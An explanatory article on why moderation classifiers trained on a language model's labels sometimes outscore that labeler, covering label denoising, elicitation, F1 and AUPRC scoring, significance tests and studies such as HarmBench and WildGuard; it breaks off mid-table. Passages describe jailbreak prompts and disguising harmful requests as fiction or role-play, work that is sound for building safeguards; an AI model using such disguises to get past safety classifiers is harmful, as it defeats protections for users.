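# Why moderation classifiers sometimes beat the language model that labeled their training data: label denoising or elicited knowledge

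## What a moderation student is, and two reasons it might beat its labeler

A moderation classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, such as a message to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply, as harmful or harmless, often with a category such as self-harm or fraud. Training one takes thousands of example texts with the right labels attached. People used to write nearly all of those labels, but many developers now have a large language model write them and then train a much smaller model on the result. The small model is the student, and the language model, together with its prompt and settings, is the labeler.

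Some students score higher than their labelers when developers compare both with verdicts written by people. This is surprising because one would expect a student to be a slightly worse copy of its labeler. One explanation is that training averages out the labeler's random mistakes (label denoising). The other is that the labels, even with their mistakes, draw out a concept of harm that the student had already learned before training on any labels (elicitation).

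### From a written policy to a classifier

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) is an early public description of the process. Policy experts write down what a platform allows and label a small set of examples by hand. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning and rewrite any ambiguous parts of the policy. They repeat this until they are satisfied. The model can then label at scale, and OpenAI mentioned an optional last step of using its labels to fine-tune a much smaller model.

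In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous general collection. Fine-tuning then trains it further on examples of one task, here texts paired with verdicts. Most students therefore have a good deal of information about threats, scams and insults in their weights before fine-tuning begins, and the elicitation explanation depends on this.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a more recent version of the pipeline. The Qwen team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, gathered over 1.19 million prompts and responses, some annotated by people and some synthetic. To label the unlabeled part, the team wrote annotation instructions, ran several larger Qwen models, and combined their answers by vote. The largest model named had 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). The combined labels matched a human-annotated check set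 with an F1 score (explained below) of more than 0.9. The team then fine-tuned students with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Other developers label their data differently. For a classifier covering finance, medicine and law, *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used three labeling models from different companies and kept an item only if at least two chose exactly the same category out of 13 kinds of harm plus "unharmful". *FlexGuard* (2026) compared three language models with human annotations on 1,000 items and had the best one label everything.

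A student trained this way never receives the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from what the flagged examples have in common. The student's training data includes the labeler's errors, so it infers the policy partly from them.

The last step is to test the student on gold labels, which people make independently of the labeler and the developers treat as correct. If the labeler influences those labels, the scores measure agreement with the labeler. For this reason, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, kept their labeler away from the test items when assigning gold labels. Choi and colleagues' three labeling models also wrote the first version of the test labels. Co-authors with banking experience then checked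 the 964 financial items, but nobody with comparable expertise checked the 771 medical and 540 legal ones. The experts agreed closely with the models on the financial items, but they were auditing existing labels, which tends to raise agreement. On the medical and legal items, a student could never outscore the three models' joint verdict, because that verdict was used as the correct answer.

### Why not run the labeler itself?

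Developers train moderation students mostly because of cost and speed. Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, an open safety model with 8 billion parameters, to label roughly 97,000 prompts, which took about 7.9 hours on a modest graphics card. One of their students, the 66-million-parameter language model DistilBERT, needed about 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor, where models of the labeler's size take seconds. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports up to 16 times the throughput of larger guards that generate their verdict as text. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) used about a hundredth of the computation to match a guard that writes out its reasoning. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select which content its slower reasoning model reviews, and in some recent launches safety reasoning still took as much as 16% of total compute.

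Labels, by contrast, are cheap. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) tested three candidate labelers and labeled 11,451 tweets for less than $0.70 in total.

A company that holds its student's weights can also run the same classifier for years, which it can't count on with a labeler it rents. In *Deprecations*, its list of model retirements, OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4. It has since scheduled the shutdown of GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o versions for January 14, 2027. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that providers may also change a model without fully documenting the change.

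### Scoring a classifier

Cruz Filho and colleagues tested their models on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. Counting any flag as a block, a confusion matrix (a table of right and wrong verdicts by type) for the labeler and the DistilBERT student looks like this:

| Prompt and verdict | Llama Guard 3 8B (labeler) | DistilBERT (student) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged (true positive) | 4,241 | 4,442 |
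| Harmful, passed (false negative) | 1,520 | 1,319 |
| Harmless, flagged (false positive) | 29 | 62 |
| Harmless, passed (true negative) | 571 | 538 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. For the student, that is 4,442 / (4,442 + 62), or 0.986. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, which for the student is 4,442 / 5,761, or 0.771. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the student's is 0.865. The benign false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, which for the student is 62 / 600, or 0.103. The labeler's figures are 0.993 for precision, 0.736 for recall, 0.846 for F1 and 0.048 for the benign false-positive rate.

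The student beats its labeler by about two points of F1 but raises more than twice as many false alarms. Those false alarms barely lower its F1 because nine in ten of the test prompts are harmful. Cruz Filho and colleagues don't claim that their students are better overall. On their main measure, which averages F1 over seven categories of harm, the labeler led 0.556 to 0.500 on the cleanest part of the test. They also gave harmful categories extra weight during training, which on its own pushes a student to flag more. A classifier's F1 can rise because it flags more readily, even if it is no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

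### Why a better score is surprising

If a student imitates its labeler perfectly on the test items, the two get the same score. To score higher, the student has to disagree with the labeler on items the labeler gets wrong.

With two possible verdicts the arithmetic is simple. Say the labeler is right on a share *a* of the test items, the student disagrees with it on a share *d*, and a fraction *p* of those disagreements fall on items the labeler got wrong. Each of those turns a wrong verdict into a right one, and each of the others does the reverse, so:

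student accuracy = *a* + *d*(2*p* − 1)

If the labeler is right 85% of the time and the student disagrees with it on 8% of items, the student beats the labeler only if more than half of those disagreements fall on the 15% of items the labeler gets wrong. If three quarters of them do, the student's accuracy is 89%. If the disagreements are random copying errors, only 15% of them fall on those items and accuracy drops to about 79%. To beat its labeler, then, a student needs something that steers its disagreements towards the labeler's mistakes.

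A small classifier beating a large model is much less surprising when the classifier was trained on good labels from another source. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform its reasoning model gpt-oss-safeguard, but those labels can contain information that the reasoning model lacks. A student trained only on its labeler's output has no such outside source of information, except perhaps its own pretraining.

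Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a way to express the size of the gain, the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler)

The ceiling is the score of the same student model when trained on gold labels. If the labeler scores 0.80, the student 0.84 and the ceiling is 0.90, the student has recovered 0.4 of the gap between the labeler and the ceiling. A value of 0 means the student did no better than its labeler, and 1 means the faulty labels worked as well as gold ones. The measure only makes sense if the ceiling is above the labeler's score. This was usually true for Burns and colleagues, who trained strong models on the labels of weak ones. But a moderation student is often far smaller than its labeler, and the ratio is meaningless if even gold labels would not lift the student above the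 labeler. A high value also doesn't show what caused the gain.

### Two kinds of mistake

A labeler's random errors change when it handles the same item again, or a reworded version of it, while its systematic errors recur on the same item or kind of item. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* describes a clear case of systematic error, in which a language model rated the specificity of undergraduates' study goals from 0 to 2. Its ratings differed from the experts' on seven of ten conversations and were too high every time. Its written reasons showed that it was also giving credit for goals being measurable and actionable. Revising the prompt raised agreement with the experts from 0.222 to 0.894, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A majority vote over repeated runs, which the guide recommends for reducing random fluctuation, would probably have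 returned the same inflated ratings.

Moderation has both kinds of error. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) shows a guard model giving different safety scores to two sentences with the same meaning. Such an error can recur whenever the wording stays the same, so re-running the labeler on identical text may miss it. The effect of re-running alone varies by model. In the reasoning guard that Na examined, sampling the reasoning again changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs.

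Cruz Filho and colleagues found two systematic errors in Llama Guard 3. It flagged personal information too rarely, and it passed some prompts from attack collections in which every prompt is harmful by design. They corrected both errors in the training data, adding the missing personal-information category to 1,711 items, so their students did not learn from the labeler's raw output alone.

A student can avoid its labeler's sampling noise and still make factual errors about as often. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a chess-playing model, describes a small model trained to reproduce a larger model's labels for chess games. The small model matched the larger model's labels more closely than the larger model matched its own on repeat runs, because the small model always gave the most likely answer instead of sampling one. But 4.5% of the small model's labels contradicted the facts of the game, compared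 with 4.7% of the larger model's.

### The two explanations

According to the label denoising explanation, the student beats the labeler by not reproducing its random errors. For example, a labeler might pass most jokes like "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" but flag a few because of small differences in wording. A student trained on thousands of these jokes finds no pattern in the exceptions, so it learns the more common label and passes them all, including those the labeler got wrong. The same mechanism is a leading explanation for gains in self-distillation, where a new model learns from an earlier model of the same design and sometimes outscores it.

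On the elicitation account, the student beats its labeler because of what its base model learned in pretraining. Suppose the labeler nearly always marks veiled threats as harmless, such as "Nice house on Elm Street, shame if something happened to it." The student's base model has seen many stories and news reports in which lines like this are threats, and it represents them much as it represents open threats. Correct labels on the open threats may be enough to link that representation to the verdict "harmful", so that the student also flags the veiled ones, even though it was trained on labels that marked them harmless. Burns and colleagues made the general argument for strong models that learn from weak ones, where the labels need only "elicit what the strong model already knows." It is much less obvious that a small moderation student has a concept of harm better than its larger labeler's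 verdicts.

Both reasons can apply to the same student, and developers can easily credit the wrong one. The Qwen team, for instance, trained models on one half of their data to correct the labels on the other half, and the final classifier gained about 0.5 to 1 point of F1 on average. They attribute the gain to removing noisy annotations, which is plausible. But the correcting model, Qwen3-32B, could also draw on what it learned in pretraining, so elicited knowledge could explain the gain too.

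### What turns on the answer

If denoising explains the gain, money should go into the labels. More labels would let the random errors cancel more completely, and a steadier labeler, such as one that answers several times per item and keeps the most common verdict, would make fewer of those errors. Such a labeler might even catch up with the student, leaving no gain to explain. If elicitation explains the gain, extra votes from the same labeler would help little, and a student with better pretraining would help more.

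The fact that more labels help doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. In the study of cybersecurity tweets, classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels beat those trained on the same number of machine labels by 2.9 to 3.3 points of F1. With 7.6 times as many machine labels, the gap shrank to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Extra labels average out noise, but they also bring in new kinds of tweets, and some of the labeler's errors may remain however many labels are added.

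The distinction between scattered and consistent errors also matters for cleaning data. *Shieldstral* (2026), a report on a 3-billion-parameter safety classifier, describes a filter that drops training items when a language model disagrees with their labels. This is a sensible way to remove scattered mistakes. But if the language model consistently misses a certain kind of content, the filter also drops correctly labeled examples of that content.

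Suppose a platform wants to catch posts that reveal someone's home address, but its labeler usually misses them. A student that beat the labeler by denoising will miss them too, perhaps more consistently, while one that beat it by elicitation may catch some. The student's higher overall score doesn't show which kind it is, so the platform needs gold labels on such posts before relying on it.

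## Checking that the student really beat its labeler

A claim that a student beat its labeler usually rests on two scores from one test set. Many things besides the student's judgment can open a gap between those scores. Before asking why a student won, a reader should check that:

1. the labeler took the test with the same prompt and model version that wrote the training labels;
2. the labeler had no part in making the gold labels;
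3. both models flagged harmless items at the same rate;
4. the lead is too large to be luck, by a test that compares the models item by item;
5. the lead appears on more than one test set.

The order matters, because there is little point in testing the significance of a lead over something that isn't the labeler.

### The same prompt and model version

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, needed a cheap way to score jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into doing what it would normally refuse. They trained a classifier to read a harmful request and a chatbot's reply, and decide whether the reply carries out the request. GPT-4 labeled the training data, using prompts that included the human annotators' instructions. The researchers adjusted the wording of these prompts until GPT-4 agreed well with the annotators' majority verdicts.

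The student was Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, trained over 15 rounds. In each round, the team generated 10,000 to 15,000 replies with 10 to 20 chat models. GPT-4 and the current student both judged the replies, and the team added the cases where they disagreed to a growing pool of training examples. The team then trained the original Llama 2 model on the whole pool. Each round corrected the student where it had disagreed with GPT-4, and its agreement with GPT-4 rose throughout.

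The final student made fewer mistakes than GPT-4, its labeler, even though training like this should produce a near copy of the labeler. The student agreed with the human majority on 93.19% of 602 replies (41 mistakes), while GPT-4 agreed on 88.37% (70 mistakes).

However, the GPT-4 in this comparison was not the labeler. It ran with a prompt that Patrick Chao and others had written for an earlier paper on jailbreaks, whereas the training labels came from Mazeika and colleagues' own prompts. In the caption to the results, Mazeika and colleagues describe their student only as "comparable to GPT-4". Elsewhere they write that it surpasses earlier classifiers based on GPT-4, which is accurate but easy to misread. The comparison doesn't include GPT-4 with the labeling prompts. When they describe how they tuned those prompts, they report high agreement with people but give no figure.

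That missing score would probably be higher than 88.37%. The annotators followed specific rules, such as not counting a harmful reply that doesn't do what the request asked for, and requiring actual code in the reply when the request is for code. GPT-4 received these rules when it wrote the training labels, but Chao and others wrote the borrowed prompt for a different test. The difference shows in a side experiment that paired harmful replies with unrelated requests. GPT-4 with the borrowed prompt was right on 78.7% of these pairs and the student on 93.4%. On random harmless paragraphs, where the rules hardly matter, GPT-4 was right every time and the student 98% of the time. GPT-4 may well apply the rules correctly when its prompt includes them.

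The choice of prompt can change which model wins. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same 1,040 chatbot replies to the HarmBench student and to GPT-4o, which they ran with four prompts from published papers. Measured against one annotator's labels, GPT-4o made 17, 22, 31 or 32 mistakes, depending on the prompt. The student made 27, so it beat GPT-4o with two of the prompts and lost with the other two. GPT-4o did not label the student's training data, so this doesn't settle whether the student would have beaten its own labeler in 2024, but a developer could report either result by choosing the baseline prompt.

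The student's own score also depends on how people run it. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, tested it on HarmBench's 602 replies alongside a newer version of GPT-4 with their own prompt. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 86.1 and the student 84.3. But Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran the same student with its official prompts on 596 of HarmBench's human-labeled replies and measured an F1 of 89.9, which would put it ahead of GPT-4.

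It may be too late to fill in the missing number, because the labels came from GPT-4-0613, which is on OpenAI's list of retirements. A developer can avoid this problem by running the labeler on the gold items when it labels the training data, with the same settings, and storing its verdicts. The settings include the number of answers per item, because a majority-vote labeler is a fair baseline only if majority voting also produced the training labels.

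### Gold labels the labeler never touched

A comparison is clearly biased when the labeler drafts the gold labels, as the three labeling models did for ExpGuard, but the test data can also be compromised in less obvious ways. Mazeika and colleagues tuned their labeling prompts on the same 602 replies they later used for the comparison, so GPT-4's score, which they did not publish, would be somewhat inflated. They also tracked the student's accuracy on those replies from round to round, and they had used their own classifier to select the replies, taking equal numbers that it flagged and passed. A clean comparison would need new gold labels, collected after both the prompts and the student were final.

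A test set can favor the labeler over the student if the labeler was used to check it. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier built by Rao and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a chatbot's response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. GPT-4 labeled much of its training data. For the test set, three people judged each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs, and the majority verdict became the gold label. The team then ran GPT-4 on the same pairs and rechecked every label that differed from GPT-4's.

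Because there are only two possible verdicts, an audit like this either keeps a disputed gold label or changes it to GPT-4's answer. Nobody rechecks items that the human annotators and GPT-4 both got wrong. The audit therefore favors GPT-4 over WildGuard, so where WildGuard still comes out ahead, its true lead may be slightly larger than the published one. If GPT-4 had won, the audit would have been a good reason to doubt the result.

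The human verdicts were also fairly noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement was 0.55 on harmful prompts and 0.50 on harmful responses, so a majority of three will sometimes be wrong. If these mistakes are unrelated to either model, they tend to shrink the measured gap between a better and a worse classifier.

### The same false-positive rate

Most students output a probability that an item is harmful, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to flag it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also causes more false alarms. On a test set of mostly harmful items, this can raise F1, as it did for the DistilBERT student of Cruz Filho and colleagues.

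To compare that student fairly with its labeler, one would raise the student's threshold until it flagged only 29 harmless prompts, as the labeler did, then count the harmful prompts it still caught. At its original threshold, the student caught 201 more harmful prompts than the labeler, so its lead disappears if the stricter threshold makes it miss that many more. Ideally, one would choose the threshold on separate data, since choosing it on the test set gives the student a small advantage. If the labeler answers only yes or no, its false-positive rate is fixed, so the student's rate has to be adjusted to match.

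A labeler that answers on a scale also has a threshold. One of the GPT-4o prompts that Wan and colleagues tested asks for a harm rating from 1 to 5. When they counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful, chance-corrected agreement with the human labels was 0.65. When they counted only 5s, as some published work does, it fell to 0.31.

If both models give scores, a developer can compare them across all thresholds at once. Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces out a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it (AUPRC) measures how well a model ranks harmful items above harmless ones. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, report both F1 and this area for a student with 435 million parameters and its labeler, Llama Guard 3. The scores are averages over three runs:

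| Test set | F1, labeler | F1, student | AUPRC, labeler | AUPRC, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.806 | 0.724 | 0.887 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.482 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.685 | 0.758 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.708 | 0.736 | 0.772 | 0.836 |

On OpenAI's test set, the student trails its labeler by eight points of F1 but by less than one point of area under the curve. It ranks the items almost as well as the labeler, but its threshold suits that test set badly. On WildGuardMix, the student leads by seven points of F1 but only 1.4 points of area, so most of that lead comes from the two models' thresholds. On ToxicChat, the student's lead is even larger by area than by F1, so a shifted threshold can't explain it.

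Switching between F1 and area doesn't change which of these two models wins on any of the four sets, but it does change the winner in some of the paper's other comparisons. On OpenAI's set, the older Llama Guard 1 beats the student by F1 (0.752 to 0.724) but loses by area (0.845 to 0.879). Lee and colleagues also trained a student without their 100,000 extra machine-written harmful requests. Adding the requests slightly lowers F1 and slightly raises the area on HarmBench, and does the opposite on WildGuardMix. A developer who reported only one measure could therefore conclude that the extra data helped or that it hurt, depending on the measure chosen.

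### A paired significance test

WildGuard's best-known result is an F1 of 88.9 for detecting harmful prompts, against 87.9 for GPT-4, but a one-point lead on fewer than two thousand items could easily be due to chance.

Two classifiers that take the same test agree on most items, and those items carry no information about which one is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the disagreements. If the student is right on *b* of them and the labeler on *c*, then:

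z = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

If the two were equally accurate, z would land above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

On a test set of 1,725 items, the size of WildGuard's, the student and the labeler might disagree on 150, with the student right on 83 and the labeler on 67. The student would then lead by 16 items, or 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, and z would be 16 / √150, or about 1.3. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about one time in five, so this result doesn't establish that the student is better. The student would have to be right on 88 of the 150 disagreements for the lead to be significant at the 5% level. A test set of about 3,900 items would also be enough if the models disagreed at the same rate and the student won the same share of disagreements.

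A test for two independent samples would be the wrong choice here because it ignores that both models were tested on the same easy and hard items. As a result, if both models are right about 89% of the time, it gives a z of only 0.9 for the same data. When there are only a few disagreements, the exact version of McNemar's test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss, is safer than the formula. Wan and colleagues used it to compare two jailbreak methods on the same requests.

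Readers can sometimes apply the test without knowing how many disagreements there were. The HarmBench student made 41 mistakes, 29 fewer than GPT-4's 70. The number of disagreements is largest if the two share no mistakes, which gives 41 + 70 = 111 and a z of 2.8. Any shared mistakes would lower that number and raise z. The student's lead is therefore unlikely to be luck, although GPT-4 was using the wrong prompt.

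WildGuard's lead on disguised prompts, which hide a request inside something like a story or a role-play, is also likely to be more than luck. On about 800 of these prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 85.5 and GPT-4 had 81.6. An equally large lead in accuracy would be about 31 prompts, and it would pass the test if the models disagreed on fewer than 250. This is only a rough guide, because F1 and accuracy can move differently. To test the lead in F1 directly, one can draw items at random from the test set with replacement, recompute both scores, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often the lead disappears.

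None of these tests accounts for luck in training. A second training run on the same data can give a slightly different student, so Lee and colleagues averaged three runs. Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard from six different base models, and all six students scored between 88.2 and 89.5 on harmful prompts, above GPT-4's 87.9. A lucky training run therefore probably doesn't explain the result. But all six scores come from the same test, so they would all be higher if its items happened to suit students trained on this data.

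### More than one test set

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared the HarmBench student with GPT-4-0613, the version that had labeled its training data, and this time the labeler did better. The test has 300 items. Three experts judged 200 jailbreak prompts and replies, agreeing about 95% of the time. The other 100 items come from XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process.

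GPT-4 matched the gold labels on 90.3% of the items, and the student matched them on 78.3%. The student flagged 26.8% of the harmless items, compared with 10.0% for GPT-4, and missed slightly more of the harmful ones (12.7%, compared with 9.1% for GPT-4). Both studies used the same GPT-4 prompt, by Chao and others, so the choice of prompt can't explain the change.

The student made 65 mistakes and GPT-4 made 29. Even if they had no mistakes in common, z would be 3.7 in GPT-4's favor. Both results are too large to be luck, yet they favor different models. This is possible because a significance test only accounts for chance in which items were drawn from one source, so it can't show whether the result would hold on items from another.

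Many of the student's false alarms came from the XSTest examples. Its training replies all answered harmful requests from HarmBench, so it may have learned mainly to recognize whether a reply does what the user asked, which a helpful answer to a harmless question also does. The test set may also have suited GPT-4's prompt. Each system did better on the test set built by its own authors, and Chao is the first author of both the prompt and the benchmark. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attack that he and his co-authors introduced in the same paper as the prompt.

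Two re-tests from 2026 gave mixed results for the student. In one, Gao found that it agreed with people on 90.1% of the 596 HarmBench replies, about three points below the original figure. He used a compressed version of the model, but its verdicts matched the stored ones on 98.7% of items, so compression accounts for at most 1.3 of those points. The student rarely missed harm (recall 0.974), and most of its mistakes were false alarms (precision 0.835).

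Wan and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Only 48 of their 1,040 replies were harmful by the annotator's criteria, and the student missed 21 of them and raised only 6 false alarms. At least 14 of the misses were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. The student's chance-corrected agreement with the human labels was 0.65, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4o with the best of the four prompts. Neither re-test included GPT-4-0613, so neither shows whether the student beats its labeler. But since the student flags too much on one set and too little on the other, no single threshold will suit both.

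A further test set helps most when it comes from a different source than the training data. The HarmAug student beat Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix and ToxicChat and lost on the other two sets. It was trained on the other part of WildGuardMix, so that test set closely matched its training data. ToxicChat is a collection of real requests to a public chatbot run by LMSYS, a research group, and WildGuardMix's training data includes prompts from another LMSYS collection. When Rao and colleagues removed the real-world prompts from WildGuard's training data, WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat dropped by 10.3 points. The same prompts may explain some of the HarmAug student's lead on ToxicChat.

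### Training labels that were not all the labeler's

WildGuard holds up better than HarmBench on the prompt check. Rao and colleagues used one version of GPT-4 for all their classification, and they tried several prompts and kept the one that scored best. On their own test set, the F1 scores are:

| Judgment | GPT-4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, all | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| Harmful prompt, plain | 93.4 | 91.7 |
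| Harmful prompt, disguised | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| Harmful response | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| Refusal | 92.4 | 88.6 |

WildGuard trails on refusals, harmful responses and plain prompts. Its overall lead on harmful prompts comes entirely from the disguised ones, so we should check what the training labels on disguised prompts contained.

The training data has about 87,000 items from several sources. GPT-4 wrote most of the plain prompts and was asked to make some harmful and others harmless, so each had an intended label from the start. The team then used GPT-4 to check items against these labels and recategorized those that didn't match. In a sample of 500, GPT-4's labels agreed with people's on 92% of prompts, 82% of responses and 95% of refusals. Another 1,888 prompts came from real conversations and were labeled by OpenAI's Moderation API. This separate classifier scores only 12.1 on the harmful prompts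 in WildGuard's test. People had written a further 9,491 prompts for earlier datasets, but GPT-4 labeled them for harm.

The team made the disguised prompts by rewriting plain ones, using tricks collected from real jailbreak attempts. For example, a plain prompt might ask for a phishing email, and its disguised version might ask for a novel scene in which a character writes one. Anyone who knows the plain prompt can label the disguised version correctly, but at test time GPT-4 sees only the disguised version and has to infer the underlying request. If each disguised prompt kept the label of its original, the student learned from information that GPT-4 did not have during the test.

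Rao and colleagues do not state that the labels carried over from the original prompts, but their description suggests they did. They refer to "intended labels", and they sort the disguised training prompts into the same 13 kinds of harm as the plain ones, which is easiest if each prompt kept the category of its original. GPT-4's check would have brought some labels closer to GPT-4's own classifications. However, the team describes that check for prompts with responses, and it is unclear whether it also covered the 22,700 disguised prompts used in training without responses.

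The table shows a lead on disguised prompts and none on plain ones. Inherited labels would produce this pattern, but so would practice with similar prompts, because the same rewriting process produced the disguised prompts in both the training and test data. When the team left the disguised prompts out of training, F1 on the disguised test prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1, below GPT-4's 81.6. The lead therefore depends on this data, but the experiment can't separate the effect of better labels from the effect of practice.

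On five public test sets of prompts, WildGuard averages 86.1 and GPT-4 84.6, but the student is ahead on only three of the five. Its largest lead, 89.4 to 84.4, is on Nvidia's AegisSafetyTest. This is arguably WildGuard's most interesting win, because it was trained on GPT-4's own labels for 3,099 prompts from the matching training set. But those prompts also made WildGuard familiar with the test's source, while GPT-4 was given no examples from it. When the human-written prompts are removed from WildGuard's training data, its score on this test falls to 79.4.

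Neither HarmBench nor WildGuard clearly shows a student beating its own labeler. HarmBench compared its student with a different prompt from the one used to label the training data, and WildGuard's student learned from more than GPT-4's verdicts.

### Causes that are neither explanation

Even a lead that is too large to be luck may have nothing to do with label denoising or elicitation. There are five other causes to rule out:

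- The labeler took the test with a different prompt from the one that wrote the labels. Running it again with the labeling prompt removes this cause, provided the model is still available.
- The developers filtered the labels, for example by dropping items on which the labeler contradicted an intended label. The student then learned from better labels than the labeler produces unaided. Training a second student on the unfiltered labels shows how much the filter contributed.
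- Some training labels came from people or from another model. The HarmAug student, for example, learned from WildGuardMix's own labels as well as Llama Guard 3's. The remedy is to retrain using only the labeler's verdicts.
- The student flags more readily than the labeler. Comparing recall at the same benign false-positive rate takes this away.
- The test items come from the same source as the training items, so the student has learned how common harm is in that source and what form it usually takes. Developers can test on a source that contributed nothing to the training data, or give the labeler some labeled examples from the shared source before it takes the test.

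## How averaging out random errors can lift a student above its labeler

A student can learn to be right nearly every time from labels that are wrong a fifth of the time. The mathematics behind this dates from the 1980s and doesn't involve pretraining, but it requires the labeler's mistakes to be unrelated to anything the student can learn. It is hard to know whether a language model's mistakes meet that condition.

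### Why random flips leave the best classifier unchanged

Suppose a labeler gets each item wrong with probability η, regardless of what the item says, as if a biased coin decided. Now take a classifier that is wrong on a share *e* of all items. It disagrees with the labels when it is wrong and the label is right, which has probability *e*(1 − η), and when it is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − *e*)η. Adding the two gives:

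disagreement with the labels = η + (1 − 2η)*e*

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, credits this result to Angluin and Laird, who introduced the coin-flip model in 1988. As long as η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so a classifier with fewer true mistakes also disagrees with fewer labels. With η at 20%, a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of the labels, one with 5% true error disagrees with 23%, and one with 10% true error disagrees with 26%. A student that minimizes its disagreements will therefore favor the perfect classifier, even though it trains only on noisy labels.

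The labeler's error is 20%, so a student with a lower error is more accurate, even if the two often disagree. By the formula, a student that disagrees with this labeler on 30% of new items has a true error of about 17%.

Learning from noisy labels takes more data. When 20% of labels are flipped at random, a 5-point difference in accuracy between two classifiers shrinks to 3 points as measured on those labels, and smaller differences take more labels to detect. In the guarantee that Diochnos derives, the number of labels needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the flip rate. A learner needs 2.8 times as many labels at a 20% flip rate as it would with clean labels, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. The guarantee applies to a learner that can search a limited set of classifiers, including the true rule, for the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Training a neural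 network only approximates such a search.

Real labelers make more errors on some items than on others. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the weakest condition under which the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones: on every item, the correct label must still be the most likely. If a labeler is wrong more often than right on some kind of item, the best classifier for its labels is wrong there too. A labeler that nearly always approves veiled threats, like the remark about the nice house on Elm Street, breaks the condition.

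Uneven noise can also make the worse of two imperfect classifiers look better. A mistake on an item with flip rate η adds only 1 − 2η to the expected disagreement with the noisy labels, so mistakes on noisier items count for less. For example, one classifier might be wrong on 4% of items, all with a flip rate of 40%, and another wrong on 2%, all with a flip rate of 10%. The first makes twice as many mistakes, but they add only 0.8 percentage points of expected disagreement, while the second classifier's mistakes add 1.6.

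### Different error rates for harmful and harmless items

Moderation labelers rarely miss harm exactly as often as they raise false alarms. Let *m* be the chance that the labeler passes a harmful item, *f* the chance that it flags a harmless one, and *q* the chance that an item with certain features is truly harmful. The chance that such an item gets the label "harmful" is then:

(1 − *m*)*q* + *f*(1 − *q*) = *f* + (1 − *f* − *m*)*q*

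This chance rises with *q* whenever *f* and *m* add up to less than 1. A student that learns these chances from the noisy labels will therefore correctly rank items from least to most likely to be harmful. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on telescope data, states that the only difficulty is finding the decision threshold.

The ideal classifier flags an item when *q* is above one half, which corresponds to a threshold of (1 + *f* − *m*)/2 on the student's scale. In the test by Cruz Filho and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 missed about 26% of harmful prompts (*m*) and flagged about 5% of harmless ones (*f*). If those errors had been random within each class, the right threshold for a student would have been roughly 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the student would flag only items with at least a 65% chance of being harmful, and would miss too many harmful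 ones. The extra weight they gave to harmful categories also pushes the student to flag more items.

The shift affects only items that the student can't classify with confidence. Where *q* is close to 0 or 1, a threshold of 0.5 works as long as *m* and *f* are both below one half. For the uncertain items, a developer needs to know the error rates, and usually can't learn them from the noisy labels alone. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that the only exception is when there are two equally common classes. Harmful items rarely make up half of a platform's traffic, so the developer needs some gold labels to set the threshold, even if denoising works perfectly.

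### A vote among similar items

The derivation compares whole classifiers, but one can also see the effect on a single item. Suppose the training set contains 15 jokes of the "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" type, and the student treats them all alike. Its verdict on a sixteenth joke then follows the most common label among the 15. If each label is wrong independently, the chance that the majority is wrong is:

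| Chance that each label is wrong | Majority of 5 labels is wrong | Majority of 15 labels is wrong |
|---|---|---|
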